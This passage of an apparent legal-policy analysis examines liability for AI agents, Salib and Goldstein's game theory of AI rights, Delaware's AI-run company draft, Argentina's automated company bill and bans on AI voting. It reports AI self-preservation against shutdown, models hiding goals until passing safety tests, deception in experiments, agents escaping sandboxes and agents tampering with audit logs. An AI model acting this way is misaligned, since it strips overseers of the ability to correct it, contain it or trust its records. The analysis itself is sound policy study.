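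The capital requirement also jumps when the chance of failure passes 0.5 per cent. At 0.6 per cent, the developer would have to hold the full $2 billion. It would therefore have a powerful reason to get the risk just below 0.5 per cent, but no reason under this rule to reduce it further. A real developer would face many risks at once, which would make the jump less abrupt. But the rarest shared failures would still have little effect on how much capital it needed, even though they could hurt the most people.

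A rule could start from a specified disaster instead of a percentage of years. A companion article in AI Frontiers notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For instance, a developer might have to show how it would pay if one faulty update affected every customer on the same day. The estimate would be rough, but the rule would take the disaster into account.

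### Liability for groups and developers

Zucca proposes that the law add up liability across entities under common control, make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. Adding up liability would undo the effect of the broker's reorganisation. If a claim against one of the ten companies could reach the other nine, the port could collect $5 million, and the software would again be worth its price.

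The weak point is the definition of "common control". A broker that could no longer use its own subsidiaries to avoid liability might get ten friends to own them on paper. A drafter could use several tests of control, such as who receives the profits, who can change the agents' instructions and who can switch them off. Companies that only rent the same model should not count as one group, or a small importer could have to pay for a stranger's accident. Developer liability is a better way to deal with risks from the model they share.

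Shavell's work supports extending liability to a second company, provided that company can observe and influence how careful the first one is. A developer that might have to pay for a deployer's accidents could refuse to serve customers who ran its agents without checks. If it could not tell how customers ran its agents, it could only raise its prices for everyone.

Even a large developer can be judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in harm. For losses that large, he suggests adding direct safety regulation, which can require a precaution whatever the company owns, or criminal penalties, since a manager may fear prison even if the company has no money. Neither replaces liability completely. A regulator has to know which precautions work, and a company that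 follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

### A defendant with nothing to lose

The same formula shows why making the AI the only defendant would achieve so little. An AI that owns nothing has a *y* of zero. It pays nothing however much harm it does, so liability gives it no reason to take even a small precaution. A fund does not change this if the law reserves the money for victims, because an AI that cannot spend a $5 million fund on its own aims loses nothing when a court empties it.

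Salib and Goldstein propose economic rights that would give future AI systems something to lose. They build their argument from a series of simple games between humans and AI. The AI in these games has goals that differ at least partly from its owner's, can plan strategically, and has moderate power, meaning that humans cannot reliably control it but it cannot be sure of defeating them.

Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI company owns its systems and may delete them. They argue that the company has good reason to do so even when a system is only partly misaligned, because a model whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system cannot pursue its goals once the company has deleted or retrained it. Each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutdown,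 retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own ends.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

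Legal duties do not help the two sides out of this trap. Salib and Goldstein reason that an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose from a fine or a criminal penalty. They compare it to a person already facing the death penalty, whom the law cannot deter with a worse punishment. If they are right, a status that only imposes liability would not deter the systems they worry about most.

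### Why protection from shutdown is not enough

Salib and Goldstein next test a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed without need. The owner can still make the AI work for human purposes, so humans now choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, while the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by ignoring it, so the two sides avoid war.

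Oddly, this peace keeps humans safe only while they go on exploiting the AI, because if they left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking. The peace is also fragile. If an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the law would have to transfer more than 1,000 from humans to the AI to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the law, so no transfer would satisfy both sides.

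The AI also has reason to doubt that the right will last. Humans give something up whenever they treat the AI better, so they are tempted to withdraw the right later. And if they expect AI systems to grow stronger, they may prefer to attack while they still have the advantage.

### Adding trade to the game

Contracts differ from such protections because both sides can gain. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a seller who values some goods at 1 and a buyer who values them at 6. At a price of 3, each ends up with 3. Without a court to enforce the deal, each is tempted to cheat. A buyer who takes the goods without paying, for example, gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. Both expect this, so they don't trade, and each is left with 1. An enforceable contract removes the temptation because the cheat has to pay damages and legal costs. This reduces the reward for cheating to 2, less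 than the 3 from an honest trade.

An AI could make ordinary bargains with humans that a court can enforce. For example, it might be able to design a vaccine that humans want in exchange for computing power, which humans own and the AI needs to pursue any goal. Humans could not rely on an AI's contract not to fight humanity, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

Each trade is worth only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack happens once and the two sides can keep trading for as long as both survive. On these figures, each side would gain more from 1,667 trades than from an unanswered attack, even without counting the 3,000 it gets from peace itself. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of such agreements. Without property rights, the owner could take whatever the AI earned, which would remove the AI's reason to trade.

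They also think an AI must have these rights before duties can be enforced against it. An AI with savings and valuable contracts has something for a court to take away, so a fine could affect its decisions. A legislature that wanted AI systems to answer for their own wrongs would have to grant them private-law rights first, and accept the added risk of an AI that accumulates wealth.

Even on the argument's own numbers, trade makes peace attractive only to a side that expects peace. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting to trade. Contract rights therefore give both sides a reason to keep the peace, but each has to trust the other to keep it too. An AI that broke into a company's servers would damage that trust, and so would a legislature that kept threatening to repeal the rights.

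Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would still have something to sell, partly because of comparative advantage, the idea that a highly productive worker can gain by leaving lower-value work to someone else. An AI could be better than people at everything and still hire a human bookkeeper because its own time was worth more on other work. This requires computing power to remain scarce. If an AI could cheaply run another copy of itself to keep the books, it would not need to hire anyone.

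### What a fine assumes about an AI

A fine can deter an AI only if the AI has goals that last long enough for the penalty to matter, takes the penalty into account when it acts, and needs what the court would take. A human trader usually meets all three conditions without anyone having to check, but an AI agent may meet none of them.

Many agents stop running when they finish a task, so a fine imposed a year later can fall only on a successor, if on anyone. Salib and Goldstein treat "AIs" as one player, and suggest that this may be realistic if copies share the same goals and can coordinate. Then a copy might avoid a crime to protect money that other copies will use. But if each copy cares only about its own task, a fine on one won't deter the others. If the developer later retrains the model, the new training may also remove the goal that made the money worth having.

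The agents in the Hugging Face attack, which were mainly trying to find out how a test scored them, illustrate the last condition. A bank balance is useful to such an agent only if it affects the agent's score. The developer could train the agent to avoid unlawful conduct, which may well be easier than paying it to, but then the developer's liability, not the agent's own, would have changed the agent's behaviour.

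In several experiments, AI systems have adjusted their behaviour to what they expected to happen. Salib and Goldstein describe one in which Anthropic built a version of its model Claude with unwanted goals, and the model decided to hide them until it had passed safety testing. They also cite work by Alexander Meinke and colleagues (version dated January 2025), which found that leading models would deceive people and protect themselves when this served the objectives they were given in the test. An older system, CICERO, played the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by making alliances and then breaking them.

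These results support part of the case for deterrence, because a system that behaves differently when it expects a test can apparently take consequences into account. But they also suggest that a fine might teach it to avoid being caught. Suppose an agent with its own money can gain $100,000 by forging a bank guarantee, and the fine is $500,000. If the authorities detect one forgery in ten, the expected fine is only $50,000, so the forgery is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $1 million to deter the agent, which works only if the agent has that much to lose.

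None of these experiments tested a fine or a payment. The Claude and CICERO results concern concealment and broken promises, and neither shows whether a model would obey the law to protect its savings. AI Frontiers says much more work is needed to learn when legal incentives would influence an AI's behaviour. It suggests that companies run by AI agents might soon provide some evidence, since the state bans do not address whether a non-person can run a company.

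A useful experiment would give agents a budget that carried over between tasks and let them spend it on something that helped with their work. The researchers could then vary the fine and the chance of detection separately. They would also need a comparison group that received the same written warning but never lost any money, to tell whether the fine had changed the agents' behaviour or they had just followed an instruction not to break the rules.

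### Punishing an AI that owns nothing

Public opinion makes a fine on AI harder to design. In surveys by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, people wanted to punish AI systems for harm but did not want to grant them assets. An AI without assets cannot pay a fine, so a law that followed both preferences might satisfy voters' anger while taking nothing from the AI. If the law also excused the owner, it would make accidents more likely.

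Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, considers the opposite approach of requiring agents without an owner to hold assets, so that they have something to lose by behaving badly. She compares this to regulators requiring banks to hold capital so that the banks act more cautiously. The analogy is imperfect because a bank's caution comes from shareholders who do not want to lose their investment and managers who do not want to lose their jobs. An ownerless agent has no such people behind it, so the requirement would change its behaviour only if the agent itself wanted to keep the money. The requirement might still be worth having as a source of compensation.

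An AI with a liability-only status has no money of its own, so the threat of losing money cannot deter it. The law could instead provide for the AI to be suspended whenever its fund ran out. Kurki's argument that a goal-seeking system has reason to avoid being disabled suggests that this could work, while Salib and Goldstein's model suggests that it would not. The difference lies in what the AI expects to happen if it obeys. An agent that does its job well can expect its owner to keep running it, so a suspension would set back whatever it was trying to do. An agent whose goals conflict with its owner's, the kind the law most needs to deter, may expect to be replaced even if it obeys, so the threat of suspension gives it little extra reason to do so.

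A drafter might try to give the AI something to lose without giving it property. The owner could promise the AI extra computing power as long as it obeyed the law, and a court could cut that extra power after a violation. This may be worth testing, but the owner could break the promise at any time, and an AI that understood this would have little reason to rely on it. If the AI could enforce the promise, it would have a contract right against its owner, and its legal status would no longer be limited to liability.

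For now, a liability-only status should work through people and companies, because they own assets, respond to the prospect of losing them, and can change an agent's behaviour by retraining it, supervising it or switching it off. A court order suspending a dangerous agent is still useful even if the agent can't be deterred, since it prevents further accidents.

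## Testing the Delaware and Argentine proposals for AI-run companies

Delaware and Argentina are both considering laws that would let AI run a company. The company would be a legal person with private-law rights, while the AI would make the company's everyday decisions without becoming a legal person itself. Because this is a company-type status rather than a liability-only one, legislators have to ask whether victims could still get compensation from someone able to pay, and whether anyone could stop the company.

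Delaware's choice will affect businesses far beyond the state. In 2022, 68 per cent of the Fortune 500 were Delaware companies, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

### Who runs and owns a Delaware AIC

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) for use inside a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which the state exempts participants from some of its rules. Each AIC would have one owner, called the member, which would appoint an AI agent as manager. The manager would be the AIC's legal agent, which would remove any doubt about whether software can bind the company.

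The draft gives the power to own assets and file lawsuits to the company (the AIC), although WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* describes the AI agent as having a type of legal personhood that includes those powers. Only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. The operating agreement, which contains the company's internal rules, binds the agent, but only the AIC and the member may enforce it. The member may also retrain the agent or dissolve the company at any time. One definition counts the agent as a "person" when it acts as manager. A drafter could prevent disputes over what this implies by adding that the definition gives the agent no rights.

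The member may be a human or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, but not another AIC. During the trial only organisations can apply, so every member would be an organisation. There must be a named human contact, but that person is not liable for the AIC's debts, and nobody has to supervise the agent day to day.

The draft deals better with agents that keep running after their owners are gone. A member that dissolves or goes bankrupt automatically stops being the member, and an AIC without a member must close down. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint a receiver to carry out the closure.

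### What a victim could collect

The member must put in enough cash, or securities that are nearly as safe, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The draft defines this with five tests. The AIC must:

- be able to stay in business
- have enough capital for the kind of business it does
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due
- have assets worth more than its debts plus a minimum amount
- hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash

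The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The draft also prohibits the AIC from paying out profits if doing so would make it fail any of the five tests.

Suppose the copper importer is a Delaware company with $5 million. It forms an AIC to do its purchasing. The minimum is $1 million, and the AIC starts with $1.2 million in cash. As before, the agent uses a forged guarantee to get $2 million of copper, but this time it loses the proceeds in another deal. The AIC now owes $2 million but has only $1.2 million.

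The supplier would first have to prove that a machine committed fraud. The draft makes this easier by presuming that an agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the AIC know anything the agent can work out from its training. Fasken is unsure how these presumptions would work in practice, but they would apply easily to a forged guarantee.

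The supplier would still be short $800,000, but the importer, as the AIC's member, is generally not liable for its debts. Nor can the supplier argue that the AIC was merely the importer's instrument or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the fraud. There are two exceptions. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, including conduct it should have known was illegal. It is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Neither exception applies here, since buying copper was the purpose and the agent came up with the forgery itself. The supplier would therefore collect at most $1.2 million. If the agent had worked for the importer directly, the importer would have owed the full $2 million and could have paid it.

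But the draft also requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce this duty. After the fraud, the AIC needs assets of more than $3 million to cover its $2 million debt and the $1 million minimum. Read literally, the duty would require the importer to add more than $1.8 million, and the supplier would be paid in full. However, the limited liability clause protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The importer could also dissolve the AIC the next morning and argue that it no longer had a company to keep capitalised.

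Whether the capital duty helps victims depends on which reading is right. If the legislature wants members to refill an AIC after a loss, it should make the duty last until the AIC has paid every claim that arose before it closed. It should also change the clause requiring an AIC to reimburse members for liabilities they incur as members. That clause has exceptions for breaches of the duties of loyalty and care and for improper payouts, but not for failure to contribute capital, so a member could try to claim its contribution back.

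Defenders of the draft can fairly reply that the importer could already limit its losses more cheaply by putting its purchasing into an ordinary limited liability company, for which Delaware sets no minimum capital. The supplier might then collect less than it would from an AIC. For its higher cost, the AIC offers the importer firmer protection from claims based on the agent's conduct, and possibly exemptions from state rules. The agency that administers a rule can veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply.

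The minimum applies to each AIC separately, so an owner could still divide a risky business among several companies. The draft lets an AIC buy insurance that protects its member but does not require insurance that would pay victims. Fasken asks whether Delaware should demand insurance or a parent company's guarantee. Either would help the copper supplier more than a small increase in the minimum. In an insolvency, the state would collect the AIC's $1,000 annual tax before the supplier or any other creditor was paid.

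### Records, disclosure and banking

The manager must document every action it takes in a signed record, which may be electronic. Regulators can inspect the records on request, and the member must keep them for at least two years after the trial ends. But creditors of a dissolved AIC can have up to three years from its closure notice to sue, so the member could lawfully delete the records before a creditor went to court. Extending the retention period to match the deadline for claims would solve this.

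Ensuring that the log is true is harder, because the agent writes it. Fasken cites recent reports of AI agents manipulating records and audit logs. The log might show a forged guarantee as genuine. The draft should require the member to keep a second record that the agent cannot alter, such as copies of messages and payments collected by a separate system.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose seven things:

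- who its owner is and how to reach it
- its registration number
- that the owner and the AIC have liability protection
- that Delaware does not endorse the business
- when the trial will end
- where to complain
- that disputes must go to the Court of Chancery

The list does not include the amount of the AIC's capital, which would be the most useful fact for the copper supplier. The supplier might refuse to ship $2 million of copper on credit to a company with $1.2 million in capital.

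The definitions give individuals an important protection by letting an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an organisation. An AIC in the trial could therefore sell to a shop but not to the shop's customers. The rule does not protect third parties that never chose to deal with the AIC. If the freight broker's agents worked for an AIC and one of them crashed a port's booking system, the port would have received no disclosure and could seek compensation only from a company it had never heard of.

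The draft excludes only one line of business, banking. An AIC may still have a bank account, and the capital rule practically implies that it will, because it counts deposits as cash. The draft does not bar AICs from trading shares, lobbying or giving money to politicians, though the sandbox committee could impose conditions when it approved an application.

### Stopping an AIC, and the end of the trial

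Delaware's powers to stop an AIC are the strongest part of the draft. The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. They could do so on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was about to break the law, or for conduct "contrary to public policy". The participant could appeal to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary chairs, but the committee's decision would be final. The Secretary, the Attorney General or a creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting outside its purpose.

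Because dissolving a company does not switch off its software, the draft also requires each applicant to swear that it is technically able to shut the agent down. The agent has no right to a hearing or to keep running, so the dispute over natural personhood and the off-switch does not arise.

The timetable could cut short tests that start late. The sandbox would last 30 months from implementation, each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. If the Act became law on 1 March 2027 and the state took the full six months allowed to implement it, the sandbox and the Act would both end on 1 March 2030. Without an extension, a test that began after 1 March 2028 could not run for the full 24 months.

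| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | The sandbox opens |
| 1 March 2028 | Last day to register an AIC and still have 24 months for a test |
| 1 March 2030 | The sandbox closes and the Act expires |
| 1 September 2030 | Latest date for the committee's final report |

Legislators might have to decide whether to extend the Act six months before they receive the final report on how it worked. The committee may publish interim reports but does not have to. The draft also does not explain what happens to existing AICs when the Act expires. It gives each AIC "perpetual duration", subject to other state law, and does not list the end of the sandbox as a reason for dissolution. A drafter should make the final report due at least six months before the Act expires and require every AIC to close by a fixed date if it does expire.

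### Norm Ai's role and the critics

The idea of an AI sandbox began inside Delaware's state government. A resolution called for the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission to draft a law, Delaware News reported. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed her own group to work out a structure. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, wrote the draft.

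In July 2026, Patibanda-Sanchez announced the AIC with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, a company that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal identity gives an AI's victims a defined party to sue and makes the AI's conduct traceable. The log and the register support the claim about traceability. The claim about victims is weaker, because the copper supplier can already sue the importer and might lose that option under the draft.

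PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes Norm Ai as leading the partnership with the Secretary's office. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the Department of State declined to answer when asked whether the state was paying Norm Ai and what they had agreed in writing. According to Fasken, a central requirement of the sandbox is that each AI have limits encoded in it and check its planned actions against them. The June draft does not include this requirement, but a committee rule imposing it would presumably create demand for products like Norm Ai's.

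Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has no overall plan for the harm that AI-run companies might cause. The draft does have rules on capital and suspension, but he is right that it leaves officials to make the most important choices, including the minimum capital and who is admitted. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and was concerned about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. On the narrower reading of the capital duty, however, the draft also shields some parties from liability.

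Fasken also reports the criticism that people in business behave well partly because they could lose their jobs, reputations or liberty. An AI manager has none of these to lose, and the draft does not provide for a human manager alongside it. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, supports the project. He thinks it would be irresponsible for the leading state for company formation to ignore AI-run companies. That is a good reason to study them, but Delaware also has money at stake. Company fees and taxes provide about a third of its revenue, and Fasken reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has acknowledged that income from AICs is part of the rationale.

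The attack on Hugging Face also made some legislators cautious. State Senator Stephanie Hansen said it and similar incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's sandbox subcommittee, answered that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), whereas Delaware plans a legal one. The distinction is correct but not very reassuring, because a legal sandbox does not itself contain an agent. An agent that broke out of its technical limits could do the damage before the Secretary knew there was anything to suspend.

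In October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer's administration. He feared that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", and that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to 1 January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by 9 November. His first fear is partly justified. A member that carelessly chose an untested agent would not owe the AIC's debts for that reason alone, but a victim could still sue the member for negligence, because the draft preserves claims against members for their own conduct.

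State lawmakers expect to take up the proposal when they return in January 2027. It needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Argentina's automated company

President Javier Milei announced his plan in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026, under the title "Argentina invites AI to break free". He promised a law for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. The bill is much less dramatic than this description. Reuters compared the two in an analysis that CNA carried in July, and found that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the outcome. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, gave cashier-less supermarkets as an existing example of such a company.

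The confusion comes from mixing up employees and administrators. Article 14 of the Argentine government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no workers for its ordinary operations. Such a company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It can still have administrators, and another article requires companies of the main types to publish their administrators' names.

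Article 14 also makes the company liable, with its own assets, for harm that its AI causes. The legal news service Diario Judicial (2026) considers the attribution of intent, liability and proof the hardest legal problem with automated companies. Article 14 arguably avoids part of this problem, because the copper supplier would have to show only that the company's system caused the loss, not what the system intended. But Article 14 sets no minimum for the company's assets. If the company had $200,000, the supplier could collect only a tenth of a $2 million judgment.

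The draft's general provisions do not support the claim that a human promoter would have unlimited liability for an automated company. Article 18 limits members' losses to the contributions they promised, except in "simple companies", a basic form that need not register. Other types of company follow the rules for simple companies until they are registered, and their representatives can be personally liable if they do not disclose that registration is pending. Neither rule is specific to AI. After registration, a promoter could have unlimited liability only under a specific exception elsewhere in the law.

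A victim's best way to hold the owners liable is Article 3, which lets a court disregard the company's separate legal status if somebody has used the company to break the law or frustrate the rights of others. The victim does not have to prove intent to defraud. This test is easier to meet than Delaware's exceptions, though the article requires courts to apply it restrictively.

The government sent the bill to Congress on 29 May, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. No later step has been reported, and CNA still described the bill as a proposal in early July.

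### The exchange between Milei and Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the Financial Times on 8 June. He argued that legal personhood would give AI "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems, and that a country that granted it could become an "AI-state" where non-human corporations govern the inhabitants (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026). He also warned that AI would become expert at finding legal loopholes, and that the threat of prison, which restrains human executives, would not deter it.

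Milei replied at length later in June. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports his argument that companies cannot go to prison either, yet the law punishes them with fines, confiscation and dissolution. He said an AI that valued its survival or resources would fear the same penalties, and might even be more careful than a human because it could calculate the consequences better. He added that people exploit loopholes too, and nobody abolishes companies for that reason. He also argued that without legal recognition, AI-run organisations would appear anyway and be harder to regulate.

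His comparison with ordinary companies leaves out the shareholders and managers whom a fine deters. Whether a fine would deter an AI is unknown, as he concedes when he writes "if". His point about recognition is better, but it applies only to organisations that register, and someone who wanted an AI to escape fines would not register it.

Argentina's bill meets Harari's objection about prison better than Delaware's draft does, although Argentina was his target. The bill requires a human administrator, who could go to prison for taking part in a crime, though probably not for supervising badly. Articles 16 and 17 also make administrators personally liable for the debts of a company whose main activity is criminal. Delaware's draft leaves the state's criminal law in force for the member but does not require any human to monitor the agent.

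Neither proposal takes away the "master key", since Delaware's excludes only the business of banking, and Argentina's lets a company whose bylaws state no purpose carry on any lawful activity. Neither limits an AI-run company's political spending, so if Harari's worry is political influence, legislators would have to address it separately.

Delaware's proposal handles loopholes better, because the Secretary could suspend an AIC for conduct that was legal but contrary to public policy. Argentina's proposal relies on courts to apply Article 3 after the damage has occurred, and Article 2 bars company registries from adding their own conditions.

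Delaware's draft also puts Milei's argument into practice more fully than his own bill does. A company needs money to pay a fine, and Delaware's draft has a capital rule. Delaware could also close an AIC within a day, whereas Argentina's Article 17 allows dissolution only when criminal business is the company's continuing and principal activity, so one forged bank guarantee would not be enough.

A separate bill on the website of Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would fill several of these gaps. Every automated company would need a person living in Argentina who is responsible for the lawful operation of its AI. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, administrators and members who had tolerated this would be personally liable for debts that arose during the vacancy. Larger or riskier companies would have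 to insure against harm to third parties, and all automated companies would have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. These clauses meet Harari's concern about responsibility while still allowing automated companies, and Delaware could copy all of them.

### A checklist for both drafts

The Argentine column covers the government's bill, not the separate one.

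| Question | Delaware | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The AIC; the member too in cases of fraud, wilful illegality or business outside the stated purpose, and perhaps through its duty to add capital | The company; its members too if a court disregards the company under Article 3 |
| From how much? | At least a minimum that the Secretary of State has yet to set; no compulsory insurance | Whatever the company owns; Article 14 sets no minimum |
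| Who can stop the company? | The member, the Secretary of State, or the Court of Chancery at the request of a creditor or the state | The human administrator can intervene; a court can dissolve it if its main activity is criminal |
| What may it not do? | Banking, anything outside its stated purpose, or test its business with individuals | Anything unlawful; Article 14 adds no limits for AI |
| When does the law end? | 36 months after enactment, unless legislators extend it | No end date, because it is a permanent reform of company law |

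## Drafting a ban on AI voting and office-holding

No American state lets an AI system register to vote. The US Constitution protects the voting rights of citizens aged 18 or over and gives citizenship to people born or naturalised in the country, which rules out software. New voters must also swear that they are citizens, and federal law requires them to give a driving licence number or the last four digits of their Social Security number if they have one.

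Rules for local elections vary more. Delaware leaves voter eligibility to each town's charter, except in Wilmington, according to *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* (Karsnitz, 2026). In that case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Delaware sued a beach town where companies and trusts can vote. It cited a clause of the state constitution that gives the vote in general elections to every "citizen" who meets certain conditions. The judge, Craig Karsnitz, answered that the clause does not apply to town elections and that, even if it did, the word "citizen" would not necessarily exclude a company. A lawyer could make the same argument for an AI with company-type status.

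An express ban would therefore change nothing in a presidential election, but it would stop a town from letting AIs vote and a court from interpreting an existing legal term to include them. It would also separate voting from the rest of an AI's legal treatment, so a legislature could create a liability-only status without anyone claiming that it included the right to vote.

### Ten thousand copies and 8,000 voters

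Suppose a town has 8,000 human voters and a charter that lets AI agents register. A firm registers 10,000 copies of one agent, which then make up 56 per cent of the roll. Even if every human voted against the firm, it would still win by 2,000 votes.

It would rarely need that many copies, because few people vote in local elections. In Seaford, a Delaware city of about 8,000 residents, 340 people voted in an April 2023 election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Businesses to Become Voters in Delaware Town's Economic Proposal*.

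| Humans who vote | Copies needed to beat them if they all agree | Copies needed to reverse a 60–40 result |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,001 | 1,601 |
| 4,000 | 4,001 | 801 |
| 340 | 341 | 69 |

A cap on the total AI vote would work better than fractional votes, because the firm could multiply fractional votes by adding copies. If the charter limited all AI ballots together to 5 per cent of the result, and humans cast 340 ballots, the AI ballots would be worth at most about 18 votes, however many copies there were. But whoever ran the most copies would control those 18 votes, which could decide a close race.

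The existing law on vote dilution might not protect the town's human voters. American courts developed it for districts with unequal populations and for schemes that weaken the votes of racial minorities. In the Fenwick Island case, Karsnitz found that each ballot was as effective as every other because every person and every entity had one vote. Ten thousand copies of an AI with one vote each would pass the same test.

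The residents would have two better arguments than the ACLU had. Copies of one agent under one firm's control would almost certainly vote as a bloc, which the ACLU did not claim about the town's companies and trusts. The residents could also cite a 1974 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a rule that weighted votes in an annexation election by the value of each voter's property. A firm that gets more votes by buying more hardware has an advantage similar to the one that rule gave owners of valuable property. A judge might reject both arguments, so the town would be safer with an express ban.

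### Company votes in Delaware

Delaware has for decades given businesses more voting rights than any other state, according to *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections* (Nissenbaum, 2026). Since 2008, Fenwick Island's charter has let property owners register to vote, whether "a natural person or artificial entity". An entity must be from Delaware and gets one vote, however many parcels it owns. A human who is an adult US citizen and has a notarised power of attorney must cast that vote.

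WHYY's *'The stuff of science fiction'* reports that 214 entities had registered to vote, making up 12 per cent of the roll. Most are trusts. The ACLU says these entities cast more votes in 2024 than one winner's margin over the leading loser.

The AIC, the AI-run company that Delaware is considering, would appear to qualify to vote if it bought a house in the town. Its AI manager could choose a candidate and instruct the human with the power of attorney to vote accordingly. A law that only forbade AI systems to cast ballots would not prevent this, because a human would cast the company's ballot.

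Fenwick Island has a safeguard against copying. Each person can vote only once there, either as a resident or for an entity, according to Spotlight Delaware, so 10,000 AICs would need 10,000 willing adults to vote for them. Officials in Newark, another Delaware city, discovered in 2019 that one developer had voted 31 times through his companies, and the city then banned entity voting.

Seaford tried to follow Fenwick Island in 2023. Its mayor, David Genshaw, cast the deciding vote in the city council and told a local station that business owners had invested money, time and sweat in the community and should have a voice, CBS News reported. The change would have given votes to about 230 entities, equal to two-thirds of the number of residents who had voted that April. The state House approved it 35 to 6, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to Fox News' *Delaware House advances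 measure allowing business entities vote municipal elections*. The bill was still in a Senate committee when the session ended, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 121* (2023).

Sources differ on how many towns allow entity voting. CoastTV lists five from the ACLU's research, while Virginia Law Weekly's *ACLU Sues Over Corporate Voting Rights* counts three. The longer list includes Dewey Beach, whose charter, as Karsnitz quotes it, gives the vote to a person who both created a trust and is its trustee, which is arguably a human's vote.

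Karsnitz dismissed the ACLU's case on 26 May 2026 and left the policy to the legislature. He expressly gave no opinion on whether the ACLU had standing, meaning the right to bring the case, although Straight Arrow News' *Delaware has 2.1M corporations* reported that he had found it did not. The Delaware Supreme Court heard the appeal on 23 September. On 13 November it paused the case to give legislators time to consider a constitutional amendment, according to ACLU of Delaware's *ACLU-DE v. Fenwick*.

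The amendment, House Bill 430, says that "only natural persons may vote" in any election in the state, and it bars treating corporations and "other artificial entities" as natural persons for this purpose. LegiScan's *Votes* (2026) shows that the House passed it by 28 to 12 in June 2026. The Senate followed by 15 to 6. The amendment needs two-thirds of all members in each chamber, so the minimum in the 41-seat House was 28. The next General Assembly must pass it again before it becomes part of the constitution, according to Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 430* (2026).

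The amendment would very probably exclude AI voters, although its sponsors were thinking of companies. But it defines neither "natural person" nor "artificial entity". If a later law recognised some AI systems as natural persons, lawyers for those systems could argue that "artificial entities" means only organisations. Using the words "human being" would prevent that dispute.

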